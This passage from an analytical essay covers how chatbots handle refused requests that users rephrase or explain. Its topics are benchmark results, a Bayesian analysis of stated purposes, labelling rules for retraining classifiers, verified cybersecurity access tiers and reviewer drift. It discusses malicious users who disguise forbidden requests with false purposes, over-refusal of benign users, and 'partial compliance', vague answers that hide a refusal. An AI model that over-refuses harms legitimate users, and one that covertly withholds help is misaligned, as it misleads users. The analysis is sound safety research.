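Clarification also made answers more harmful, according to another model that scored each answer from 1 to 5. Zheng and colleagues counted a conversation as harmful if its worst answer scored at least 4. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of harmful conversations rose from 7.9% after the first answer to 12.2% by the end of conversations with clarification. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 4.3% to 22.4%, and for Qwen3-Next-80B from 9.4% to 65.0%.

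Some of this increase arises because each conversation is scored by its worst answer. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being harmful, 10% of first answers would be harmful, but 34% of conversations with four answers would contain a harmful one. Conversations without clarification allow a rough correction for this effect. The average worst score of GPT-5.4 rose by 0.7 points in those conversations and by 1.3 in conversations with clarification. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the increases were 1.8 and 2.4. About half of the rise for GPT-5.4 and three quarters of the rise for Qwen3-Next-80B therefore also occurred without clarification.

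It is also unclear how bad these answers were, because the scoring prompt contained one instruction and one response, without the conversation history. A detailed answer to the marketing student may therefore have got the same score as an identical answer to an impersonator, although a policy might permit it for her. Other answers probably included material that no harmless aim required, and the scores don't separate these from answers that a policy might permit.

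Zheng and colleagues describe two ways in which a model can become more helpful and still handle the conversation badly. In "unsafe recovery", the model gives more useful information but becomes far more harmful. Their example is Qwen3-Next-80B, which had the highest usefulness and the largest increase in harmfulness. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 30 percentage points in usefulness with a much smaller increase in harmfulness. In "redundant recovery", later answers largely repeat earlier ones. GPT-5-mini was the most useful commercial model in conversations with clarification, but also repeated itself the most. Repetition is partly unavoidable in such a test, because a model that has covered most of the checklist has few new items left to mention.

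When users clarified by explaining their purpose, usefulness rose about as much as when they asked again, but harmfulness rose only 0.32 points above the model's average, compared with 0.84 for asking again. This is presumably because the model tends to answer the original question when asked again, whereas an explanation leaves open what kind of help to give.

For the benchmark, Zheng and colleagues grouped conversations by how much of the checklist the first answer covered, from nothing to more than half of what the model provided when it knew the purpose. In conversations with clarification, the average worst score ended up between 3.0 and 3.3 in every group. They conclude that a hard first refusal gives no lasting safety advantage.

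That conclusion is a little too broad. The groups reflect how useful the first answer was, not how harmful. In a separate regression, each additional point of harmfulness in the first answer went with 0.56 more points over the whole conversation, so a safer start did matter somewhat, partly because the first answer can itself be the most harmful one. The simulated users also never gave up. If a real fraudster leaves after a strict refusal, the refusal has worked, because the fraudster gets nothing more from that chatbot.

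The larger limit is that every simulated user was harmless. Zheng and colleagues chose this deliberately, to complement tests with malicious users. A model that accepted every explanation would score very well on usefulness, and its results wouldn't show how often it would accept a false one. CarryOnBench can therefore measure whether a chatbot responds to a clarification, but not whether it can tell a clarification from a disguise.

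### What a stated purpose is worth as evidence

A chatbot doesn't have to be certain that an explanation is true. It can treat the explanation as evidence, whose strength depends on how much more often honest users offer it than dishonest ones do. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the user is malicious, after the explanation = odds before × (share of malicious users who give it ÷ share of benign users who give it)

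Suppose the chatbot refuses 10,000 users, of whom 5% are malicious. If 60% of the benign users and 50% of the malicious ones then state a harmless purpose, those who do so will include 5,700 benign users and 250 malicious ones. Malicious users make up 4.2% of this group, only slightly less than the original 5%.

Now suppose that some users also offer evidence. The newsletter writer might paste in the draft of her article and ask the chatbot to check it. This is easier for her than for a fraudster, who would have to invent a draft. (Proof of identity or profession could be even stronger evidence.) If 40% of benign users and 5% of malicious ones offer such evidence, the chatbot receives it from 3,800 benign users and 25 malicious ones, and the risk falls to 0.65%.

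Whether these reductions are enough depends on how much damage a wrong answer could do. Without any explanation, there are 19 benign users for every malicious one, so answering them all is worthwhile only if helping a malicious user is less than 19 times as bad as refusing a benign one. A stated purpose raises that limit to about 23, and evidence raises it to 152. A sentence of explanation might well be enough for a question about parody accounts, though the chatbot probably didn't need it. Even a limit of 152 may be far too low for instructions that could get someone killed.

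Relying on evidence also disadvantages users who can't provide it. In the example, 5,700 benign users and 475 malicious ones offer none, so 7.7% of that group is malicious. If the chatbot refuses the whole group, it turns away 60% of its benign users, many of whom had only a passing question and no draft to show.

Models differ in how much they respond to explanations. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks that could serve attack or defence, added realistic statements of context to 50 of its tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 4.8 and a DeepSeek model behaved almost the same with and without these statements, while other models behaved differently. A model that ignores an unsupported statement can't be fooled by it, but an honest user gains nothing by making one.

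### What happens when a phrase becomes known

The shares in this calculation can change. If a certain explanation gets people an answer, some will tell others, and those with forbidden aims have the most reason to listen. The table keeps the share of benign users who give the explanation at 60% and varies only the share of malicious users who give it.

| Malicious users who give the explanation | Malicious share of everyone who gives it |
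|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 4.2% |
| 60% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 7.3% |

When a user rephrases a refused request and explains its purpose, the explanation is at first very good evidence that the request is benign. Once malicious users give the same explanation as often as benign users do, it no longer distinguishes the two groups. When malicious users give it more often, it counts against everyone who gives it, including benign users whose behavior hasn't changed and whose explanation is still true.

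A company that measures the value of users' explanations before its chatbot relies on them will therefore overestimate their later value. Its old log came from a chatbot that didn't reward explanations, and deploying one that does changes the data, an effect known as performative prediction. Evidence such as a draft can also lose value, though more slowly if it is hard to fake.

If the company discovers the abuse at the 90% stage and starts refusing everyone who gives the explanation, it blocks 450 malicious users and 5,700 benign ones. The malicious users will presumably switch to another explanation, while many benign users will keep telling the truth. In a later log, the original explanation might come almost entirely from honest people, and a classifier trained on that log would accept it again.

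Honest users can also learn what to say. If 90% of them gave the explanation too, the malicious share would be back at 5%, and the explanation would not help the chatbot distinguish honest users from malicious ones.

### Labelling the refusal and the retry

A company that wants to learn from refused requests has to decide what a second attempt means. Four simple rules lead to different mistakes.

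| Labelling rule | What it gets wrong | Effect on the next classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Treat every retry as an attack | Clarifications, narrowed requests and honest repetitions | It refuses people because they explain themselves |
| Treat every retry as a sign of over-refusal | Disguises, and forbidden first requests that the user later narrowed | It accepts disguises, and some requests that it had rightly refused |
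| Judge the whole conversation | Believable disguises, and true explanations that reviewers distrust | It copies the reviewers' idea of a trustworthy user |
| Judge what an answer would enable | Requests for which the purpose decides whether the same answer is allowed | It refuses or answers everyone who wants the same information |

Suppose the log contains 1,000 pairs of a refused request and a second attempt. The second attempt is permitted in 950 pairs and disguises a prohibited request in the other 50. Labeling every second attempt an attack would mislabel the 950 permitted ones. The next classifier would learn to treat a stated purpose as a sign of an attack, and might refuse the newsletter writer even if she mentioned her newsletter from the start.

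Treating every retry as a sign of over-refusal mislabels 50 second attempts and labels the other 95% correctly. But those 50 are disguised versions of forbidden requests, and the classifier learns from them to allow such requests. The rule also labels the first request in each pair as acceptable. If 150 of the permitted second attempts were narrower versions of requests that the policy forbids, the chatbot was right to refuse those 150 first requests. It was also right to refuse the 50 that were later disguised, so 200 first requests are labeled wrongly.

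So each message in a pair needs its own label. It may also help to label the chatbot's response separately from the request. The grading instructions in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) count a response to an ambiguous request as an error if it withholds help from a user with a legitimate purpose, but count a clarifying question as appropriate. Under such a rule, the company could record that the newsletter writer's first request was permitted, that its wording left her purpose unclear, and that the chatbot should have asked what it was.

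### Judging the whole conversation

A reviewer who reads the whole conversation can see whether the user's explanation fits the request, which neither message would show on its own. If someone says he wants to warn readers, but turns down warning signs and insists on a step that only an impersonator would need, his explanation looks less likely.

The method can still produce more wrong labels than calling every retry an over-refusal. If reviewers recognize 30 of the 50 disguises and wrongly distrust 5% of the 950 permitted attempts, they make about 68 mistakes, compared with 50 under the simpler rule. When few users are dishonest, the accuracy of trusting everyone is difficult to improve on. The company should therefore count missed disguises and rejected honest users separately, and decide how many of one it would accept to avoid one of the other.

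*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to judge conversations in a way that human reviewers could copy. Before each answer, the model considers everything the user has written so far, works out an innocent and a malicious interpretation, and scores the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. It then gives the conversation an overall risk score, which determines whether it answers fully, answers with limits or declines. A reviewer might hesitate over a conversation because both interpretations are plausible or because neither is, and the two plausibility scores record this difference, which a single label would lose.

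But the scores depend on what the reviewer counts as suspicious. Miah and colleagues list claims of an academic or professional purpose as signs of manipulation, while Zheng and colleagues treat very similar statements as harmless justifications. Each choice makes sense for its own dataset, because the researchers knew or had decided who was malicious. In a company's log, the marketing student's sentence could fit either category, and a classifier trained on both datasets would have learned from contradictory labels for sentences like it.

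The tests of the trained model don't show whether it can tell an honest clarification from a disguised attack. In attack conversations, it found signs of manipulation in 4% of first messages and 85% of seventh messages, and in harmless conversations it found almost none. It also answered 93% of harmless requests in two standard tests of over-refusal, but those tests consist of single requests, so they don't include honest users who explain themselves after a refusal. CarryOnBench doesn't include dishonest users who do so. A better test would include both kinds of user and have them give the same explanation.

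The refusal may also sway reviewers. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way a chatbot had responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in people's judgments of what it ought to do, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. The participants were not trained reviewers, but the result suggests that refusals influence reviewers as flags and suggested labels do. A company could reduce this effect by having reviewers label the user's opening request before they see the chatbot's response. Hiding the refusal in the rest of the conversation is harder, because the user's next message often mentions it.

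### Judging what an answer would enable

Reviewers can avoid some of the guesswork about whether a user is honest by judging what the answer would let a person do. A list of signs that an account is fake helps readers a lot and an impersonator very little, so the chatbot can give it to both. Detailed help with passing a fake account off as genuine would help an impersonator whatever reason he gives. If reviewers base the label on the answer, lying about his purpose doesn't help him in either case.

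This requires reviewers to look closely at the content, because a vague answer can still be unsafe. Uppaal and colleagues sorted their models' answers to ambiguous requests by type. Answers that stayed on the risky topic but kept to generalities were unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 52% for direct answers and 19% for answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it. This suggests that reviewers shouldn't accept an answer just because it contains no steps. It doesn't prove that vagueness causes harm, because the models may have given general answers to the more dangerous requests.

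Automatic graders may be too lenient on answers to ambiguous requests. When Uppaal and colleagues compared their grader with four human annotators, its severity scores for these answers were about 0.7 points lower on a scale from 0 to 3. For clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests, the difference was less than 0.1. A company that used such a grader to label rephrased requests would make most of its mistakes on the ambiguous ones, where it most needs help.

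The rule is also too blunt when a policy depends on purpose. The newsletter writer may need to describe a fraud in enough detail for readers to believe it, and a fraudster could use the same paragraph. If the company labels the paragraph by its worst use, the writer can't get it however well she explains herself, but if the company goes by the most likely use, the fraudster can get it too.

A company could first judge what the answer would enable, and read the conversation only if that doesn't settle the label. Many repetitions and narrowed requests wouldn't need the second step, because their answers would be harmless or dangerous no matter who asked. Reviewers could give the rest a third label, such as "depends on an unverified purpose", and leave those pairs out of the training data for a simple allow-or-refuse classifier. Forcing them into one of two labels would train the classifier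 on a distinction that the reviewers couldn't make themselves.

All of this assumes the company still has both the refused request and the rephrased one. Someone whose request is refused may open a new conversation and explain herself there. If the chatbot answers this time, that conversation may never be flagged, and the company may be unable to train on unflagged conversations. Reviewers then see the refused request without the explanation that followed.

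## Who keeps asking: switching models, giving up and verified access

After a refusal, some people start a new conversation with the same company's chatbot. Others take the question to a different chatbot or drop it. The company then retrains its classifier on requests from the people who remain, so the mix of requests it learns from depends on who leaves.

Suppose 5% of borderline requests are malicious. If refusals drive away a fifth of all users, the malicious share is still 5%. If they drive away a fifth of the benign users but only a twentieth of the malicious ones, it rises to 5.9%. If the rates are reversed, it falls to 4.2%. Researchers have begun to measure how many users leave, but they know much less about which ones.

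### Stopping after a refusal

Counting the people who stop after a refusal can exaggerate its effect, because people who send risky requests often stop early whether or not the chatbot refuses. With Koala-13b, an open research model, users were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal than after an answer. When Kireyev adjusted for the content and riskiness of the requests, the gap shrank to about 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The adjusted effect was larger for early versions of GPT-4, at 17 points for the March 2023 release and 10 points for the January 2024 release.

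A user who sends no further message may not have left, though. One user sent GPT-4 the same question about a Second World War game in two conversations within a month. GPT-4 refused once and answered once, and the user continued only the conversation with the answer. The conversation with the refusal counts as abandoned, although the user may have started again. This could be common, because in the three largest groups of WildChat conversations, 77–84% of the matched pairs came from a single internet address.

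Kireyev's method doesn't measure whether people stop using a chatbot altogether. He cites earlier research on a banking chatbot, where about 45% of long-term departures followed a single failure. But those failures weren't policy refusals, and the figure doesn't show how many customers experienced a failure and stayed.

The logs are even less informative about who leaves. A refusal by GPT-4o lowered the rate of further messages by 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample chosen to contain a higher share of risky requests. Kireyev used only requests with some sign of risk from both samples, and the typical risk score was slightly higher in the general one, so the difference doesn't show that ordinary users give up more easily than dangerous ones. A high score is also not enough to tell what a user is trying to do.

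### A softer refusal

How a model words a refusal may affect whether people stay. For one version of GPT-4, further messages fell by about 17 points after short refusals and about 10 points after long ones, although the model may have given short refusals to different kinds of requests than long ones.

*Let Them Down Easy!* tested the form of the response directly. Each of 480 American participants sent two prewritten questions to each of four chatbots, for 3,840 question-response pairs in total. The researchers assigned participants a harmless motive for one question and a malicious motive for the other. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might play a humorist compiling a book, or a person looking for material to offend a particular group. The chatbot answered fully, refused flatly, refused with a reason, offered something related, or gave what the researchers call partial compliance,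 a deliberately vague response that never states that it is a refusal. In the joke example, partial compliance was a remark about wordplay and unexpected punchlines, without a joke.

Participants rated each response on seven-point scales, including how frustrated they felt and how likely they were to use the chatbot again. Their ratings depended mainly on whether the response matched their expectations, and hardly at all on the motive. Participants rated all four kinds of refusal below a full answer, but partial compliance lowered the positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The nine language models examined rarely gave partial compliance, and reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked it last.

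These ratings measure how participants perceived the chatbot, not whether users leave it. A participant who says she would use it again has nothing to lose and didn't need the jokes. A humorist with a deadline would soon notice that she still had no jokes. But she might not realize that the chatbot had held anything back, much as a Facebook user may not notice that a comment is hidden. She would then have no reason to explain her purpose, and a company that counts only explicit refusals would record her request as answered.

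The one difference by motive was that participants with a malicious role reacted more negatively to refusals than those with a harmless role. If real users behaved like this, refusals might drive away the malicious ones first. But the researchers couldn't confirm that people stayed in their roles, and participants playing a malicious role didn't need the answers they were refused. The persistent users in Kireyev's logs, who mostly repeated or escalated what the model had refused, suggest that users can be annoyed by refusals and keep using the model.

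### Taking the question elsewhere

People who get a flat refusal at least know to look elsewhere. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, studied this choice with data from LMArena, a site where users send a prompt, receive answers from two models and pick the better one. They used a discrete choice model to infer from people's choices how much they value different features of the options. Their analysis covers both the decision to send a risky prompt and the choice of a model that might refuse it.

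Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares than open-source ones, but they also refused more often. Their strictness let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could further concentrate the market in proprietary models.

This kind of sorting would also give each company different training data. Suppose people send 900 ordinary prompts and 100 risky ones. A strict chatbot attracts 80% of the ordinary prompts but only 40% of the risky ones, and the rest go to a more permissive competitor. Risky prompts then make up 5.3% of the strict chatbot's traffic and 25% of the competitor's. Even if both companies correctly labeled random samples of their own traffic, they could still disagree about how often the public asks for risky things. These percentages don't show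 which company gets more malicious users, because many risky prompts have harmless aims.

LMArena users are a poor guide to how many people would switch models. They come to compare models, and some probably send a risky prompt just to see which one refuses. They lose nothing by preferring the other answer, while a subscriber who leaves may lose saved conversations and have to pay for another service. They also see both responses at once, so a refusal can appear next to the answer they wanted. Kireyev cites an analysis of about 50,000 votes from the site, formerly called Chatbot Arena, in which refusals on ethical grounds won only 8% of comparisons, against 36% for other responses. That is a strong preference, but someone with only one chatbot open might never learn that another model would have answered.

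Other people keep using the chatbot but stop asking about the subject. If the newsletter writer still uses it to correct her grammar, she looks to the company like a satisfied customer, because its logs don't include the requests she decided not to send.

### Verified access to cybersecurity help

Companies can also move some users out of ordinary traffic on purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing software or someone planning to attack it. Because the wording doesn't show which, OpenAI began a pilot in February 2026 in which it also considered who was asking.

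In April, OpenAI added tiers for people who could verify that they were cybersecurity defenders, and gave the highest tiers a more permissive model. It launched its wider cybersecurity program, Daybreak, in May and introduced the current tiers, Blue and Red, in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the company's similar scheme, which has three tiers.

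| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking repairs |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations only | Authorized security assessments and controlled vulnerability research |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Much the same as Daybreak Blue |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations only, up to 75 users | Authorized attacks on systems to find their weaknesses |
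| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations only, up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

OpenAI requires individual applicants to have a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key for signing in. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID, sometimes a live selfie, and a description of their security work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must also show evidence such as a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly listed vulnerability. A smaller firm without this evidence can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

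Approval doesn't remove every restriction. Anthropic forbids extortion and denial-of-service attacks in all tiers, for example, and both companies warn that approved users may still have some requests refused.

OpenAI says it aims to use objective criteria, including strong identity checks, to serve legitimate users of all sizes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. But the same checks exclude some of those users. People under 18 and people in some regions can't join Daybreak. Neither company admits individuals on a free plan. A freelance tester can apply for the lower tier but not for the one meant for offensive testing, and a new firm may have to wait a year. Someone who needs to stay anonymous, or who has one question about a suspicious file, might not apply at all.

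People can also lose access by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that it removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue because of its own technical error, and it told them to apply again without guaranteeing approval. In the OpenAI forum post *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one user reports losing access this way after more than a month and then being found ineligible. Support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. If this unconfirmed account is accurate, the user lost trusted status without asking for anything different.

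### Why a credential is harder to fake

Anyone can copy a stated purpose, but a credential depends on something outside the conversation, such as a passport, a company register or an accreditation body. Faking one takes more work than typing a sentence, and knowing that somebody else has one doesn't help. The company can also withdraw it, and someone who loses a verified account may have no second identity to offer, whereas a fraudster can replace a failed explanation in a minute.

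A credential is still only evidence about a person and doesn't establish what they want today. An employee of a respectable firm can misuse the firm's access. Accounts can also be stolen, lent or sold after passing every check, which weakens the evidence further.

Several of the programs' rules address this problem. OpenAI requires a security key, which holds a secret that can't be copied to another device, so a stolen password isn't enough to sign in. The key doesn't stop its owner from handing it over, or an intruder from using a computer where the owner is already signed in. OpenAI also forbids sharing and reselling access. Anthropic requires organizations with Defense Access to replace their software's access keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen one works. It planned to stop accepting long-lived keys for the program from 15 December 2026. It also keeps data from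 the program to monitor misuse, though some organizations are exempt.

A few stolen verified accounts can matter a lot because they give access to a model that refuses less. Suppose verified accounts send 6,650 legitimate requests and 50 malicious ones, so that only 0.75% are malicious. If the less restricted model gives an attacker ten times as much useful help, those 50 requests do as much damage as 500 answered by the ordinary model. Reviewers might also judge the malicious requests too leniently, since coming from a verified account makes a suspicious request seem more legitimate.

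### The requests left in the public channel

Verified access changes the mix of requests in the public channel even if no malicious user gets through the checks. Suppose there are 10,000 identically worded borderline cybersecurity requests, of which 500 are malicious and 9,500 legitimate. If 70% of the legitimate requests move to the verified channel, 2,850 legitimate requests and all 500 malicious ones remain in the public channel. The malicious share of public requests rises from 5% to 14.9%, although no user has changed their aim or wording.

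The table shows how this depends on the share of legitimate users who move. (All of these shares are invented.)

| Legitimate users who move | Legitimate requests left | Malicious share of public requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 | 5.0% |
| 30% | 6,650 | 7.0% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 9.5% |
| 70% | 2,850 | 14.9% |
| 90% | 950 | 34.5% |

A classifier retrained on public traffic will learn the higher figure if the labels reflect what users wanted, for example because investigators followed up some accounts. It will treat the same sentence as three times as likely to be malicious as before. A company that refuses everything above 10% would go from answering these requests to refusing them all. If reviewers judge only the text, they give identical requests the same label before and after the move, so nothing in the labels would make the retrained classifier stricter.

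This complicates the earlier description of composition shift, in which the mix of requests changes but the label of any given text stays the same. When the label depends on an aim that isn't in the text, a change in who asks can change the average label for identical words. A classifier given only the text can't distinguish this from a change of standards, even though each request would still get the same label as before.

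The new refusals may then change the mix of users again. If half of the remaining legitimate users leave and all the malicious ones stay, the malicious share rises to 26%, which makes the refusals look justified. If half of each group leaves, the share is still 14.9%. The company can't easily tell which is happening, partly because it rarely learns what a refused user would have done with an answer.

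However, 14.9% is the correct chance that an unverified request is malicious, and a company might reasonably be more careful because of it. Before the verified channel existed, refusing this wording would have turned away 19 legitimate users for every malicious one. Now it turns away 5.7, and the other 6,650 legitimate users can still get help through the verified channel. That may be an improvement for requests that could lead to serious damage.

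But the improvement leaves people who can't or won't verify themselves worse off, though their requests are as legitimate as before. So the company should judge whether the policy allows the wording without considering what share of the users currently sending it are malicious. Reviewers could label requests from both channels by the same standard, without knowing which channel each came from, and the company could use the malicious share only to decide how cautious a threshold to set on the public channel. If fewer legitimate users then moved to the verified channel, the company could relax that threshold without relabelling anything.

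The mix of requests will also differ between models, because verified users don't move all their requests. As of November 2026, according to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, so a security researcher with Blue access gets the same safeguards on Astra as everyone else. On Sol, the reduced refusals are off by default. Astra's ordinary traffic may therefore keep more of its legitimate security questions than Sol's does, and a classifier trained on one model's public requests could be too strict or too lenient for the other's.

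## When rarer violations change what people call a violation

A company that blocks the worst requests changes what its reviewers read, and this may change what they object to. In laboratory experiments, when examples of something become rare, people often start to count milder cases as examples. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies of this effect, all with students at Harvard.

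### Dots, faces and research proposals

In the first study, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours ranging from purple to blue, and said whether each was blue. For some students, half the dots always came from the bluer half of the range. For the rest, that share stayed at 50% for the first 200 dots and then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The first group's answers hardly changed.

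| What students judged | Number of students | What the researchers varied | Effect on the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue dots | 21 | Blue dots became rare | Widened |
| Blue dots | 39 | The same, but students knew in advance that blue dots would become rarer | Widened |
| Blue dots | 91 | The same, but some students had instructions to be consistent, with or without a bonus | Widened in every group |
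| Blue dots | 37 | Blue dots became rare suddenly or gradually | Widened about equally |
| Blue dots | 22 | Blue dots became more common, from 6% to 50% | Narrowed |
| Threatening faces | 48 | Threatening faces became rare | Widened |
| Unethical research proposals | 84 | Unethical proposals became rare | Widened |

Payment didn't prevent the change, but it may have weakened it. The third study's statistical model compared each group with students who saw a constant share of blue dots. The gap was 22.0 for students with no special instruction, 27.8 for those told to judge the same colour the same way throughout, and 15.3 for those who were also offered the chance of a bonus. The bonus was only $10 for each of the five most consistent participants, so a company could offer its reviewers a stronger incentive. Levari and colleagues tried warnings, instructions and payment only with the dots.

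The study of research proposals is the closest to moderation. Students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals. Other people had already rated the proposals from 1 (definitely shouldn't be allowed) to 7 (definitely should). The researchers called a proposal unethical if its average rating was 4 or lower, ambiguous if it was above 4 and up to 6, and ethical if it was above 6. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that would make them itch and describe it as a remedy for itching.

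For half of the students, unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%. These students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals in the last 48 trials than in the first 48, while the other students' decisions stayed about the same. Like reviewers, the students read a text and decided whether to permit something, and no later event could prove them right. But they weren't applying a written policy, which might have steadied their judgments.

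### Why the category widens

One explanation is that people judge each case relative to the others they have seen. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe range-frequency theory, which combines two comparisons. In a simple version,

judged severity = w × (position between the mildest and worst recent cases) + (1 − w) × (share of recent cases that are milder)

Suppose both comparisons count equally, so w is 0.5, and a case lies halfway between the mildest and the worst. If half of the recent cases are milder, its judged severity is 0.5. If severe cases then become rare and 94% of recent cases are milder, the same case scores 0.72. A wider range should reduce this effect. If the worst recent case were twice as far from the mildest, the score would be about 0.6 instead. Albrecht and Spektor cite a 2022 study by Levari in which widening the range of the rare category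 reduced or removed the change.

Another possibility is that people notice they have been saying "not blue" almost every time and say "blue" more often to compensate. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested this by telling people after each answer whether it was correct. The 51 participants included in the analysis did the dots task both with and without this feedback. As blue dots became rare, they called more ambiguous dots blue without feedback and fewer with it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who receive feedback notice their false alarms and become more cautious.

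Habit probably can't explain the whole effect, though. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, people rated how similar colours were without sorting them into categories, and their ratings still depended on whether one category made up 90% of the colours or half of them.

A third account, by the psychologist Robert Wilson, predicts each answer from the current item, recent items and recent answers. After several purple dots, the next dot looks bluer by contrast, but people also tend to repeat their last answer, which works against the change. Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, applied Wilson's model to 60 younger and 60 older adults. Among those who saw blue dots become rare, the share who called a particular purplish dot blue rose from 19% to 73% in the younger group and from 30% to 58% in the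 older one. In the model, older people repeated their previous answers more, which may partly explain why they changed less.

Which explanation is right matters for moderation because it affects how long the change might last. A contrast with the last few items could fade over a lunch break, while a new idea of what counts as fraud could last for years. Either kind of widening is a norm change, but only a lasting one would justify asking whether the policy should change. Albrecht and Spektor say it isn't clear whether range-frequency effects restructure a category permanently, and the experiments don't settle this because they took place within a single session.

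### How well the effect has held up

The dots result has been replicated in several later experiments, including the one by Lyu and colleagues. The evidence for more complex judgments is weaker. Devine and colleagues found a significant change in judgments of research proposals among younger adults but not among older ones. The older adults also took about 2.4 seconds longer over each proposal, so slower or more careful judgment may partly protect against the effect. Devine and colleagues point out that real judgments are often hours or days apart, and that nobody knew whether the effect would persist across such gaps.

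*How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of images of skin lesions, found that without feedback the category widened only slightly, by too little to distinguish from chance. Albrecht and Spektor describe research in which the effect appeared in judgments of women's bodies but not men's, and they doubt that it is universal. Clearer Thinking, which replicates psychology studies, repeated an experiment on body size and didn't reproduce the main result, but says a feature of the experiment probably explains the failure. FORRT's page *Prevalence-induced concept change*, which nominates the original work for replication, describes the effect as robust but suggests collecting new data, ideally in laboratories.

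So the effect seems fairly well supported for rapid judgments of colour without feedback, but less certain for slow decisions about text, which are the kind moderators mostly make.

### From rare violations to a stricter classifier

The effect could nevertheless make a classifier stricter over time. The classifier removes clear violations, so reviewers see mostly mild cases and begin to mark more of them unacceptable. The company retrains the classifier on these labels, the new version blocks some of the mild cases, and reviewers then see even milder ones. This is a hypothesis, because no known study has tested it on content moderators or on people who label data for chatbot safety.

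A small model with invented numbers shows how far it could go. Suppose requests have harm scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the policy forbids everything above 0.6. Reviewers who went only by the policy would reject everything above 0.6. Reviewers who went only by comparison would reject the worst 40% of whatever they read, since that is the share they rejected before the classifier existed. Real reviewers might do a little of both, with a weight of k on comparison. If the classifier blocks everything above t and reviewers read only what it lets through, they draw their line at

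b = 0.6(1 − k) + 0.6kt

The company then retrains the classifier, and b becomes the new threshold. With k = 0.25, the threshold starts at 0.6, falls to 0.54 and then 0.531, and settles at about 0.529.

| Weight on comparison (k) | Threshold after the first retraining on filtered requests | Final threshold | Permitted requests blocked, per 1,000 originally sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
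| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.529 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.429 | 171 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 600 |

The final threshold is performatively stable. Reviewers accept every request that still reaches them, so the classifier appears to miss no violations when measured against their labels. Reviewers no longer see the 71 permitted requests that it blocks, so they can't label them acceptable. Even a modest reliance on comparison moves the line, but the classifier ends up blocking everything only if reviewers ignore the policy completely.

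If reviewers also read a random sample of blocked requests, t stays at 1 for the requests they see, and in this model their line stays at 0.6. Sampling wouldn't help if users themselves had stopped sending violations, as some Facebook users may have done after a deletion. The company might then need to add some old, severe cases to what reviewers read. Levari's 2022 result gives a reason to think this could keep their line steady, though nobody has shown that it does.

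Sampling can also have the opposite effect. OpenAI's moderation team selected likely violations for labelling, and Meta prioritizes them for review. If moderators behave like the students who saw blue dots become common, such queues would make them more lenient towards borderline cases. Of two companies with the same policy, one could therefore become stricter and the other more lenient because they fill their queues differently.

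The retrained model may also depart from the reviewers' labels. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on sequences in which one category became rare, and it became biased towards the common category, the opposite of what people do. In a test where the rare category made up 16% of items, the network identified only 61% of them, although nearly everything it placed in that category belonged there. A moderation classifier trained mostly on acceptable requests might also miss rare violations, which could partly offset the reviewers' stricter labels.

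According to Medical Xpress (2018), Daniel Gilbert, one of the psychologists behind the original studies, suggested that institutions might need mechanisms to guard against the change because knowing about it isn't enough, though nobody yet knew what would prevent it. The later work on feedback offers one possibility, but a moderation company has no independent set of correct labels to base feedback on. Senior reviewers who read the same filtered queue could give the feedback, but their standards may have shifted too, and if the classifier gives it, reviewers will learn the classifier's boundary.

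### Why reviewers might become more lenient

Rarity can also make people miss violations. Lyu and colleagues describe a simulated baggage check in which participants missed guns and knives more often when 2% of bags contained them than when 50% did. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals failed to detect fake identity documents when these were rare. A threat buried in a long conversation is perhaps more like a knife in a suitcase than an ambiguous dot, because the reviewer has to find it before judging it. The same reviewer could miss some serious violations and be too strict about mild ones that are easy to see.

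Constant exposure might also dull reviewers. *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation* confirmed an earlier finding that people condemn a false headline less after seeing it repeatedly. Moderators often see the same scam script or insult many times, so it might bother them less over time. But the experiment repeated the same headlines, so it doesn't show that reading a thousand different threats makes the next one seem milder. Dulling also differs from a contrast effect. A reviewer who has just read a death threat may find an insult mild by comparison and still be horrified by the next death threat, whereas a dulled reviewer would react less to both.

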